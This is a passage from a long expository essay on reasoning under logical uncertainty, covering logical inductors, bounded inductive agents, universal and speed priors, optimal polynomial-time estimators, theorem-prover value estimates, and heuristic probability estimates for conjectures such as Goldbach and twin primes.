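Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. The deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. Until then, the trader is down by up to $4.50 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains another 50 cents each day and exploits the market.

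A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by building one. Their algorithm has four stages.

The algorithm starts by listing every efficiently computable trader. It does this by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit and stopping the program when its time runs out.

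Next, the algorithm caps each trader's losses. It makes copies of the trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If an order could take a copy's losses beyond its budget in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down.

The algorithm then combines all the copies into a single trading firm. The copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and the kth trader joins the firm on day k. Since a copy can lose at most b dollars, the firm can lose at most the sum of b · 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is $2.

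Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm cannot make a profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm consists of two traders who trade φ. At a price of p, one orders 0.7 − p shares and the other orders 3 × (0.4 − p), where a negative order is a sale. The two orders cancel when 1.9 − 4p = 0, so the price is 0.475. It is closer to the second trader's 0.4 because the second trader bets more heavily.

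With many sentences, each order may depend on all the prices, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices still exist. A continuous rule can raise the price of every sentence the firm wants to buy, lower the price of every sentence it wants to sell, and keep all prices between $0 and $1. By the theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Over all days, the firm therefore gains at most $1.

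It follows that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader that did would have limited losses, so its copies with large enough budgets would trade exactly as it does. Such a copy would gain without limit, and so would its fixed share of the firm. The other copies' shares can lose at most $2 in total, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited, which is impossible.

### A trader that spots a pattern

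Suppose a program f takes longer to run as its input grows, but always returns 0, 1 or 2. For any particular input, PA can prove that the output is one of these numbers by tracing the program's steps, but it cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Let φₙ be the sentence "f(n) is 0, 1 or 2", and suppose the market price of φₙ on day n is 60 cents.

A trader can wait for a day n on which φₙ costs less than 90 cents and buy one share. It then buys nothing more until the deductive process has confirmed φₙ, which may take a very long time. The share is then worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained at least 10 cents, and it starts looking for the next sentence priced below 90 cents. Because it never holds more than one unconfirmed share, it never risks more than 90 cents.

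If φₙ cost less than 90 cents on infinitely many days n, the trader would complete infinitely many rounds and exploit the market. The market is a logical inductor, so this can't happen. From some day on, the price of φₙ on day n must stay at 90 cents or more. The same argument works for 99 cents and for any other price below $1, so the price approaches $1. (The actual proof uses a continuous version of this trader, which buys a fraction of a share when the price is only slightly below the threshold.)

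The algorithm's prices adapt because the traders on the losing side run out of money. To keep φₙ at 60 cents, other members of the firm have to sell it at that price, and they lose 40 cents on each share once the process confirms φₙ. As their budgets run down, they can no longer sell enough to match the purchases, so the price has to rise.

The trader bets on a regularity that has held so far, and does not need to understand why f returns only these three values. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many formulas without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After Hardy had confirmed enough formulas, he had reason to trust the next one before proving it.

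### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that they or earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. The proofs usually show, as in the example above, that some trader could exploit the market if the prices lacked the property.

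Each sentence's price converges to a limit. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, gaining more than 20 cents each time. The limits also form a coherent probability assignment. Demski's prior is coherent too, so the advantage of logical induction is in how its prices behave before they reach the limit.

As with the theorems about f, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 for any sequence of theorems that a program can write out quickly. Prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences whose truth is still unknown. In the example, exactly one of "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "f(n) = 2" is true, so their prices on day n add up to nearly $1, even if nothing yet indicates which is true. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices come to add up to about $3.

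When no quick method can predict which claims are true, the prices approach the frequency with which those claims are true. Consider the claim that the digit of π at position A(n) is a 7, where the function A grows so fast that nobody could calculate the digit. If these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. The theorem assumes that each claim can be proved or refuted and that 10 percent of the claims are true in every infinite selection an efficient program can make, even if the program uses the market's prices to choose. Passing the Benford test requires this kind of result, and logical induction combines it with coherence in the limit.

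Calibration needs more careful conditions. Suppose PA proves or refutes each sentence in a quick sequence, and on infinitely many days n the price of φₙ is between 79 and 81 cents. If the share of true sentences among those φₙ converges, its limit is between 79 and 81 percent. If the share doesn't converge, it still keeps returning to that range or arbitrarily close to it.

Correct prices can produce a record that looks badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block depend on whether a single remote digit of π is even, so 50 cents is the right price for each. But if the sentences in the block of a billion turn out to be true, at least 90 percent of all the sentences so far will be true, and a record of 50-cent prices will look badly calibrated. A logical inductor still learns to price these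 sentences near 50 cents if the digits are hard to predict.

Calibration is also a weak property by itself, since a forecaster whose 80 percent predictions come true too rarely can improve its record by giving 80 percent to statements it knows are true. A stronger theorem rules out detectable bias. If a program selects sentences from the sequence, and a reasonably fast computation can establish, before the next selected sentence comes up, whether the last one was true, then the average difference between price and truth value on the selected sentences approaches zero. Statements about digits of π that a computer will soon calculate can meet this condition. Famous conjectures may not, because a forecaster may have to give probabilities for many others long before one is settled.

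The limiting price of an independent sentence is always strictly between $0 and $1. Suppose the price of φ fell towards zero although PA could not refute φ. A trader could spend 50 cents when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, getting at least one share each time. It would spend at most $1 in total, but in any plausible world where φ is true, the value of its shares would grow without limit. The price therefore cannot approach zero. If the shortest program that outputs φ has k bits, the limiting price is at least C · 2⁻ᵏ, where C is a positive constant that does not depend on φ.

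This also means that a logical inductor based on PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent, although it becomes confident that no contradiction has a short proof. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most g(n) symbols" approaches $1. The theorem of Sawin and Demski implies that some compromise of this kind was unavoidable.

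Prices also become accurate for sentences about the prices themselves. If the price of φₙ on day n is well inside some range, then the price of the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is in this range" approaches $1. If it is well outside the range, the price of that sentence approaches zero. The paradoxical sentence χ shows why the theorem excludes prices at the edge of a range. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents, and traders cannot tell precisely enough which side of 50 cents it is on to make a profit.

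### Objections

Almost all of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, and it would still be a logical inductor. The criterion alone therefore doesn't constrain the price of Goldbach's conjecture on a particular day, and Dai's agent would need such a constraint to act on that price.

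The early prices can also be badly incoherent. In one of the paper's examples, the price of ψ on day 17 is 1 cent and the price of "φ and ψ" is 12 cents. The usual formula for conditional probability divides the second price by the first, which would make φ 1,200 percent likely if ψ is true. The definition of conditional price therefore caps it at $1.

The algorithm limits how often a trader can profit from a pattern, but the limit is extremely high. The trading firm gains at most $1, and the other copies' weighted losses total at most $2, so the weighted gains of any one copy are at most $3. If the trader that buys φₙ is 100th on the list, its copy with a budget of $1 has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰¹. That copy could make up to 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars, enough to profit by 10 cents in each of nearly 10³² rounds. The actual number of rounds may be much smaller, but the construction does not guarantee it.

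Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, argue that no theory could in practice give people the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and that the realistic aim is a reasoner that learns from repeated problems. Garrabrant and colleagues add that a single sentence belongs to many sequences. The claim "f(32) = 17" is one case of "f(n) = 17" and also of "f(32) = n", and what the market learns about each sequence affects the claim's price. This is a reasonable defence of logical induction for claims about computations, because many similar claims have been settled. It is weaker for a famous conjecture, since few closely related claims have been settled.

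The running time is a separate problem. To cap a trader's losses, the algorithm has to consider every plausible combination of truth values for the sentences involved, and there can be 2ᵐ of these for m sentences. It then searches for suitable prices by trying one set of fractions after another. *Logical Induction* describes the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The paper measures speed in market days, not hours, and calculating the prices for day n could take longer than running f(n). The theorem about f still has content, because the time needed for day n is a fixed function of n. If f(n) takes much longer than that to run, the price becomes accurate before anyone could calculate the answer. But for most computations that people care about, it would be quicker to run the program.

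*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies two related gaps in the theory of logical induction, which sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a given task requires.

Another objection is that the prices depend on the designer's arbitrary choices about which traders to include, what order to list them in and how much weight to give each. Garrabrant and colleagues chose traders that run in polynomial time mainly for mathematical convenience, and they note that a stricter time bound would give a faster but less capable market. For theorems and refutable sentences, these choices affect how soon the price becomes accurate but not its limit. For independent sentences, they can also affect the limit. The criterion requires the limit to be strictly between $0 and $1 and to fit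 with the limits of related sentences, but many values satisfy both conditions.

Bayesian reasoners also have to start from some prior, and their initial differences often fade if they share enough evidence. Similarly, the influence of the list of traders fades for sentences that the deductive process eventually settles, but it can be permanent for independent sentences, which the process never settles.

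One objection is that the market does not reward a trader for being right about a sentence that is never settled. Suppose PA is consistent. One trader buys shares in "PA is consistent" and another buys shares in its negation. The first is right, but the deductive process will never publish either sentence, and some plausible worlds will always favour the second trader.

The usual answer is that plausible worlds still provide meaningful prices for sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only when someone proved a sentence, the market would merely predict provability. The prices of such a sentence and its negation would then both fall to zero. In logical induction, the sum of the two prices approaches $1 because exactly one of the two sentences is true in each plausible world.

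Traders can also profit from independent sentences by betting on how they are related. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead.

This reply shows that the prices of unsettled sentences must be consistent with one another, but they could still be far from the truth. A coherent set of prices could give "PA is consistent" a limiting probability well below one half, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their theorems do not guarantee a high one. Someone who wants a module to be right about such sentences has to add something to the criterion, such as a preference for certain traders or a stronger deductive process.

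### From prices to decisions

A module also has to be useful to an agent that makes choices. The obvious method, choosing the action with the highest expected utility according to a logical inductor's market prices, does not work because the market would need prices for what would happen if the agent took an action that it will not take. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals again. One solution is to have the agent sometimes choose at random, so that it might take any action, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require this.

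Their alternative, the boundedly rational inductive agent, learns about choices instead of sentences. On each round, the agent faces a set of options, picks one and estimates the reward it will receive, which is a number between 0 and 1. It considers a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
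2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. On the tests, the total reward must fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised, without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with binary digits of π. On round t, the agent can take either the value of the digit at position 2ᵗ or a guaranteed payment of x. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate can be below x on only finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, taking them earns 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting that hypothesis either.

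The same is true of promises even closer to one half. So in the long run, the agent's estimate must be at least x and at least about one half. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must also earn that much on average. It can do this only by choosing the digit on nearly all rounds where x is below one half and the guaranteed payment on nearly all rounds where x is above it. The agent learns to value an unknown digit at one half, although it may value it quite differently at first.

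The algorithm for such an agent holds an auction on every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money and can no longer outbid the others. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance. For example, the ith hypothesis could receive 1/(n · i²) on round n. Over time these allowances add up to an unlimited amount for each hypothesis, but the total paid out per round approaches zero.

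This takes much less computation than setting prices in a logical inductor. The agent's running time exceeds the limit it sets for its hypotheses only by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that some extra time is unavoidable except in trivial cases. The agent judges hypotheses only by the rewards it receives, so it never has to work out what a rejected option would have brought.

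In return, it gives up most of what makes logical induction a theory of mathematical belief. The agent estimates rewards instead of assigning probabilities to sentences, so its estimates need not respect the logical relations between sentences. Its guarantees are also about the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could include the coherence of a logical inductor, and whether the theory could help build better practical systems.

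## Learning mathematical truth from examples

A designer could also try to build the module by machine learning, training a program on many mathematical statements with their answers so that it can predict the answers to others. The program would learn the rules of mathematical judgement from the examples, so nobody would have to write them down. How well this works depends on how closely the examples resemble the statements the module will be used on.

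### Sentences as a string of bits

PA's theorems can be recorded as a string of bits in which the Nth bit is 1 if PA proves the Nth sentence of arithmetic and 0 if PA refutes it. *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2018) proposed filling in this string with the universal prior, a general method for predicting sequences. The universal prior gives a string the probability that a program whose code was chosen by coin tosses would print it. Strings with a simple pattern have short programs, so they start out far more likely than patternless strings of the same length. Programs can approximate these probabilities but cannot compute them exactly.

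The predictor gets its data from a search through all the proofs in PA, shortest first. When the search finds a proof of sentence N, the predictor updates on the Nth bit being 1, and when it finds a refutation, on the bit being 0. Each update also changes the probabilities of the missing bits. Demski had earlier described this idea and pointed out problems with it, but Slepnev was not sure the problems were real. He expected the probability of a theorem to approach 1 long before the search reached its proof, because the predictor would learn shortcuts, such as the rule that B is provable whenever A and "if A then B" are. He did not want the method to settle on probabilities for independent sentences such as the consistency of PA, many of which he called "basically hallucinations".

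Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, asked which theorems supported this. She knew of a 2011 proof that a version of the method learns to predict regular bits scattered among irregular ones. But nobody had proved that it learns relations between bits it has not yet seen. If two unseen bits are always equal, the method will predict the later one correctly once it has seen all the bits before it, but until then it might give the two different probabilities.

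Slepnev retracted his claim. He had assumed that if a hypothesis starts with a positive probability and the data always fit it, its probability must rise to 1. He then found a simple counterexample. Suppose a prior gives a weight of one half to each of two hypotheses:

- X: every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits are coin tosses.
- Y: every odd-numbered bit is 0, and the even-numbered bits are coin tosses.

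Suppose also that every bit is 0. Each odd-numbered bit halves the weight of X relative to Y, and each even-numbered bit reverses the change. Just before every even-numbered bit, X has probability 1/3 and Y has 2/3, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. This is still the probability for an even-numbered bit after a million zeros. Slepnev would have been surprised if the universal prior failed this way, but he could not prove that it wouldn't.

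Garrabrant replied that if the universal prior does avoid such failures, it does so because of its particular collection of hypotheses, not because of how Bayesian updating combines them. Suppose every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Now add a hypothesis that gets every odd-numbered bit right. Each odd-numbered bit doubles this hypothesis's weight relative to one that treats those bits as coin tosses. It can then give the next even-numbered bit a 90 percent chance of being 0. This mistake divides its weight by ten relative to a hypothesis certain of a 1, but four more odd-numbered bits multiply it by sixteen, and the cycle can repeat forever. In a logical inductor, a trader could bet on the even-numbered bits alone and profit from every such mistake.

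Slepnev thought this was a complaint against Bayesian reasoning in general. Garrabrant agreed, but only for cases where the prior gives the true sequence probability zero. Arithmetic is one of these cases, since no program can print a string that agrees with PA on every sentence PA settles. Kosoy applied the methods of logical induction to sequence prediction in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017). An incomplete model, such as "every even-numbered bit is 1", describes only some of the observations. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2018), predictors that use such models can handle environments at least as complex as themselves, which classical Bayesian inference cannot.

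### Slow proof search or imitation

Dai had a different objection to Slepnev's proposal, which applies even if the universal prior picks up every computable pattern. A short program could search all PA proofs up to length 10¹⁰⁰, then print 1 for each sentence it proves, 0 for each sentence it refutes, and the result of a coin toss for every other sentence. This program would predict every revealed bit correctly, because those bits also come from a proof search. Dai could not think of a comparably short program that would do as well, apart from versions with a different length limit. After enough updates, the predictor would therefore consist almost entirely of such programs.

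This would make it useless as a mathematical intuition module. It would assign probability one half to any statement the search leaves open, and for the others it would imitate a search that no computer could finish.

Dai also considered training the predictor on a human mathematician's probability estimates instead of on theorems. The predictor might eventually find, among all programs, one that imitates that mathematician. The imitation could judge more statements than she has time for, but its judgement would be no better than hers. Dai did not know of any training data that would avoid both problems.

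Slepnev suggested replacing the universal prior with one that favours fast programs. Steiner pointed out that a prior based on speed alone would favour a lookup table, which stores the known answers and gives no information about any others. The speed prior is a compromise that penalizes a program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. A table of 1,000 answers has a penalty of about 1,000 bits for its length, and a search that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps has a penalty of 1,000 bits for its running time. A short, quick rule that gets most of the answers right might have a smaller penalty than either, even after adding a penalty for its errors. Such a rule is roughly what one would want from mathematical intuition, but neither Slepnev nor Steiner showed that the speed prior would find one.

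### Optimal estimators

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) tries to assign probabilities to only some mathematical sentences. Kosoy and Appel think "7,614,829 is prime" has a meaningful probability because a direct test can settle a bet on it within a known time. They are much less sure that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has one, because nobody knows how long a bet on it would take to settle, or whether it would ever be settled. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does.) They are even more doubtful about the continuum hypothesis.

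Their theory is about families of questions. For each size k, there is a probability distribution over questions x, and f(x) is 1 if the answer to x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that outputs a number for each question in time bounded by a fixed power of k. It is optimal if every rival Q with the same kind of time limit satisfies

E[(P(k, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

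where E is the average over questions of size k and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every c. In other words, no quick program has a noticeably smaller average squared error on large questions. If a quick program cannot tell certain questions apart and 30 percent of them have the answer yes, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is 0.3.

A simple example uses a one-way function F, which is quick to compute but that no quick program can reverse. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist but have not proved it. Suppose x is a random string of bits and y is a random selection of positions in it. Someone who sees only F(x) and y has to say whether x has an odd number of ones in those positions. By a theorem of Goldreich and Levin, no quick program can do noticeably better than chance. Always assigning probability one half is therefore optimal, with an average squared error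 of 1/4. This holds even if F never gives the same output for two different inputs, so that F(x) and y completely determine the answer.

Optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Among questions with estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, for instance, roughly 70 to 80 percent have the answer yes, provided such questions are not too rare. Any two optimal estimators for the same family also nearly agree on average. But because the definition concerns averages, an optimal estimator can be badly wrong about a particular question.

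Optimal estimators are closely connected to betting. A gambler who buys S(x) shares in "yes" at a price of P(k, x) gains (f(x) − P(k, x)) · S(x). Kosoy and Appel prove that, under suitable conditions, no quick rule for choosing S makes a noticeable profit against an optimal estimator, averaged over random questions of one size. A logical inductor instead limits a trader's total gains over all days, and that limit can be extremely high. The optimal estimator's guarantee is stronger, but it requires the designer to specify the distribution of questions in advance, whereas a logical inductor covers every sentence.

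Kosoy and Appel also prove a result about false suppositions, which Dai's agent must make when it considers actions it will not take. If it is hard enough for quick programs to detect that a supposition is false, estimates conditional on it are still well defined, up to small differences. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) notes that this works only as long as the reasoner lacks the resources to discover that the supposition is false.

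Optimal estimators do not always exist. Suppose there is only one question of each size. At every size, either the program that always outputs 1 or the program that always outputs 0 has no error. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as both, so it must be nearly certain of the right answer to every large question. If no quick program can find those answers, there is no optimal estimator. This problem can be avoided by giving the estimator an advice string for each size, which can contain the best short program for that size. Optimal estimators then exist for every family, under a slightly looser standard for ε(k), but the advice may be impossible to compute.

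The more useful existence theorem applies when a program can quickly produce random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. The hidden-bit questions qualify because a program can choose x and y, compute F(x) and count the ones, although it could not have worked out the answer from F(x) and y alone. With a time budget of K steps per program, the estimator generates about (log K)² solved examples and runs every program of up to about log K bits on them. It then applies the program with the smallest total squared error to the new question. The number of programs it tries is bounded by a fixed power of K, so the procedure is still quick in theory. The guarantee for this kind of learning requires the examples to come from the same distribution as the questions the estimator will face.

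### Beliefs about kinds of world

A learned module could also represent its beliefs in a way that reflects the logical structure of statements. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) uses the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's method of dividing all possible worlds into finitely many kinds, even when the worlds have infinitely many objects. The method describes which kinds of object exist instead of listing the objects.

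In a language whose only relation is "is less than", sentences with one quantifier ("for every" or "there is") can distinguish objects only by whether they are less than themselves, so there are two kinds of object. A kind of world is defined by which kinds of object exist in it, so there are 2² = 4 kinds of world. Sentences with two nested quantifiers can also describe how an object relates to a second one. The first may or may not be less than the second, the second may or may not be less than the first, and the second may or may not be less than itself. This gives 2³ = 8 kinds of second object and 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of them. The first object may also be less than itself or not, so there are 2 × 256 = 512 kinds of first object and 2⁵¹² kinds of world.

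Every statement in the language is equivalent to a list of the kinds of world in which it holds. For example, "Every object has a smaller one" is true in the worlds where each existing kind of object comes with some smaller object. Huang gives each kind of world a weight, and the probability of a statement is the sum of the weights on its list. Adding another quantifier splits each kind of world into more detailed kinds and divides its weight among them.

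Some of these descriptions are contradictory, and no program can always tell which. But if a description is contradictory, a simple check will eventually rule out all of its more detailed versions. The reasoner then redistributes its weight among the closest remaining descriptions. Until that happens, the contradictory description keeps its weight, so two logically equivalent statements can have different probabilities. These contradictory descriptions are a concrete form of the "impossible possible worlds" that Dai and Yudkowsky discussed in 2005.

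Huang proposes that the reasoner could learn the weights by playing against itself, as programs have learned Go and chess. The players take turns in a game about whether descriptions are consistent, and the resulting beliefs guide a search for proofs. If players never give zero weight to a possibility they have not refuted, the prover proves only valid statements.

Huang did not build such a system, and calls the analysis a thought experiment because of the amount of computation required. With three nested quantifiers, the language above has 2ᴹ kinds of world, where M is a number with about ten billion digits. The definition of a limit in introductory analysis already uses three nested quantifiers. Huang suggests treating some combinations of properties as indistinguishable to reduce the computation, but a prover that did so could miss some proofs.

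### What a theorem prover estimates

Practical theorem provers learn a number that guides their search. AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is silver-medal standard (Google DeepMind, 2024). It builds a proof in Lean step by step. A policy network proposes the next step, and a value network rates the resulting position so that the search can concentrate on promising ones. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a value close to 0 means the proof is nearly complete, while a large negative value means that it is far from complete or that the search has reached a dead end.

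*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open system whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. Its value estimate predicts −d, where d is the depth of the remaining proof. If a step splits a goal into several, the prover has to prove all of them, and d depends on the deepest branch. The system stores the proofs it finds and learns from them. It also spends less effort on theorems it has never proved, so that it can practise on those at the edge of its ability.

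Other provers use different scales. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that uses the same model to propose steps and estimate values. *IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities, scores a position 1 if it is solved and 0 if it has failed, and combines ratings from Lean and a language model for positions still open. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), developers typically reward a prover only for completing a proof. A value trained on that reward estimates the chance that this particular prover will succeed. Many recent provers don't need this estimate because they write a whole proof at once instead of searching step by step.

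The distance to a proof and the chance of finding one both differ from the probability that a statement is true. A theorem whose shortest proof has depth 300 is as true as one with a proof of depth 3. If a score falls as the distance to a proof grows, even a perfectly accurate score would be very low for the depth-300 theorem, and also for a false statement or a true one that the axioms cannot prove. A prover's chance of success can rise with more training, which has no effect on whether the statement is true.

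One could try to estimate the probability of a statement by comparing its value with that of its negation. This may work for routine exercises, where one of the two usually has a short proof. For Goldbach's conjecture, the comparison would be misleading because it depends on which answer is easier to prove.

Mathematicians seem to judge whether a statement is true separately from whether they can prove it. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) describes a mathematician who maintains a web of confidences in related statements. To test a conjecture, she looks for the special cases and consequences whose answers would tell her most about it. If her confidence falls far enough, she starts trying to prove the negation. She can also be nearly certain that a conjecture is true while seeing no way to prove it, a combination that a prover's value estimate cannot express.

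Provers have begun to settle open questions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a prover called AxiomProver solved and formalised Fel's conjecture, a research problem in algebra. Such results add to the settled statements that a module could learn from.

### The selection problem

The module learns from settled statements, but an agent needs it for unsettled ones. The two groups can differ systematically, because how easy a statement is to settle may be related to whether it is true.

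Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematicians have considered 1,000 Π1 conjectures, half of them true. Most of the false ones have small counterexamples, which a computer soon finds, while few of the true ones have short proofs:

| | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | 450 |
| False | 450 | 50 |

If only 10 percent of settled conjectures were true, compared with 90 percent of open ones, a predictor that learned the frequency from settled cases would be well calibrated on every test anyone could give it, but would badly underestimate how many open conjectures are true. More settled cases would only make it more confident in the wrong frequency. With different percentages, it could overestimate instead.

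A better predictor would consider how many cases of each conjecture someone had checked. But it would still have to learn from settled conjectures how strongly a long run of successful checks supports one. Dai's proof-search program is an extreme example of the same difficulty. It is perfect on every labelled example, and training never penalises its coin tosses on unlabelled ones.

Designers could reduce the problem by training a predictor on what mathematicians knew in 2000 and testing it on conjectures that were open then but have since been settled. Mathematicians had at least made some effort to settle these conjectures and failed. But the test leaves out conjectures that are still open, which may differ from the settled ones.

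A program can also generate hard statements with known answers, as in the hidden-bit example. It could derive theorems through long chains of random steps, keep the theorems and their negations as examples, and hide the proofs. Kosoy and Appel's existence theorem would then apply, but only to statements from the same process. They point out that an optimal estimator's values seem meaningful only for questions that its distribution can produce. Nobody can draw conjectures with known answers from the distribution of open conjectures, since a conjecture whose answer is known is no longer open.

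## Estimates that treat mathematical facts as if they were random

Mathematicians can often treat the facts behind a conjecture as if they were random and calculate how likely the conjecture would then be, instead of relying on how earlier conjectures turned out. The result is a heuristic estimate, which rests on the assumption that quantities are independent or random unless there is a known reason to think otherwise.

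### Confidence without a proof

The mathematician George Pólya set out rules for plausible reasoning in mathematics in 1954. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, explains them with Bayes's formula. Suppose a conjecture A implies B, and B turns out to be true. Then

P(A given B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B given not-A) · P(not-A)).

Suppose A starts at a probability of 0.5. If B had only a 1 percent chance of being true if A were false, confirming B raises the probability of A to 0.99. If that chance were 95 percent, confirming B would raise the probability of A only to 0.51.

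If A is Goldbach's conjecture, the fact that 10,000,000 is a sum of two primes is only weak evidence for A, because primes are common enough to make this nearly certain whether or not A is true. When Gowers wrote, computers had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The philosopher Alan Baker had argued that even this should add little confidence, since almost all numbers are larger. Gowers thinks this objection is persuasive only if there is reason to suspect that small numbers are unrepresentative.

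Better evidence comes from counting the ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes. A random model of the primes starts with a 1/ln n chance that a number n is prime, discards multiples of small primes, and raises the chance for the remaining numbers to compensate. The model predicts that even multiples of 3 have about twice as many such sums as other even numbers of similar size. Its predictions match the actual counts very closely, which would be very unlikely if the primes did not behave randomly in this respect.

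Under the random model, an even number near 4 × 10¹⁸ should be a sum of two primes in more than 10¹⁵ ways. The chance that it has none is negligible, and the chance is even smaller for larger numbers. Almost all the risk of a counterexample is among small numbers, which computers have checked. This partly answers Shalizi's complaint that the rules of probability do not determine where a first counterexample would probably be.

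The primes are not random, so some hidden structure could still prevent a huge even number from being the sum of two primes. Gowers therefore adds a "no-coincidence principle", that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. On his account, calling Goldbach's conjecture almost certainly true means that reasons of the kind its failure would need are very rare. This is a version of the frequency reading of probability, applied to possible explanations instead of conjectures.

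The estimate then depends on what the reasoner knows about such explanations. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925 to fourteen decimal places. Someone who treated its decimals as random would put the chance of it being this close to a whole number at about one in a trillion. But number theory explains why it is so close, and someone who knew that 163 has special properties would have been less sure of that estimate.

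### Twin primes

The twin prime conjecture shows how to make and correct such an estimate. Nobody can calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, so the simplest guess is to multiply their separate chances of being prime, each about 1/ln x, to get about 1/(ln x)². In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call this step the presumption of independence, which means treating two events as unrelated when we have no information about how they are related. Adding up 1/(ln x)² for x up to one million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

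The two events are in fact related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Division by 3 works the other way. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability (2/3)² = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it only when x leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Each larger prime p contributes a factor of

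(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²,

which is 15/16 for p = 5 and approaches 1 as p grows. Together with the doubling, these factors multiply to about 1.32.

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the resulting formula in 1923. It predicts 8,248 pairs below one million, and the true number is 8,169. A random count with that average would typically miss by about 90, so the error of 79 is no larger than chance would produce. (The common shortcut 1.32 · N/(ln N)² gives only about 6,900, because it ignores the greater density of primes among smaller numbers.)

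The predicted number of pairs grows without limit, so if the pairs are independent, infinitely many exist with probability 1. But the uncorrected method gives the same answer for pairs x and x + 1, which is wrong. The only such pair of primes is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. Christiano and his co-authors conclude that this probability measures the uncertainty due to chance and leaves out the possibility that someone will notice a connection that overturns the estimate.

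### Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam showed in 1971 that this would be likely for most exponents even if the powers were random numbers.

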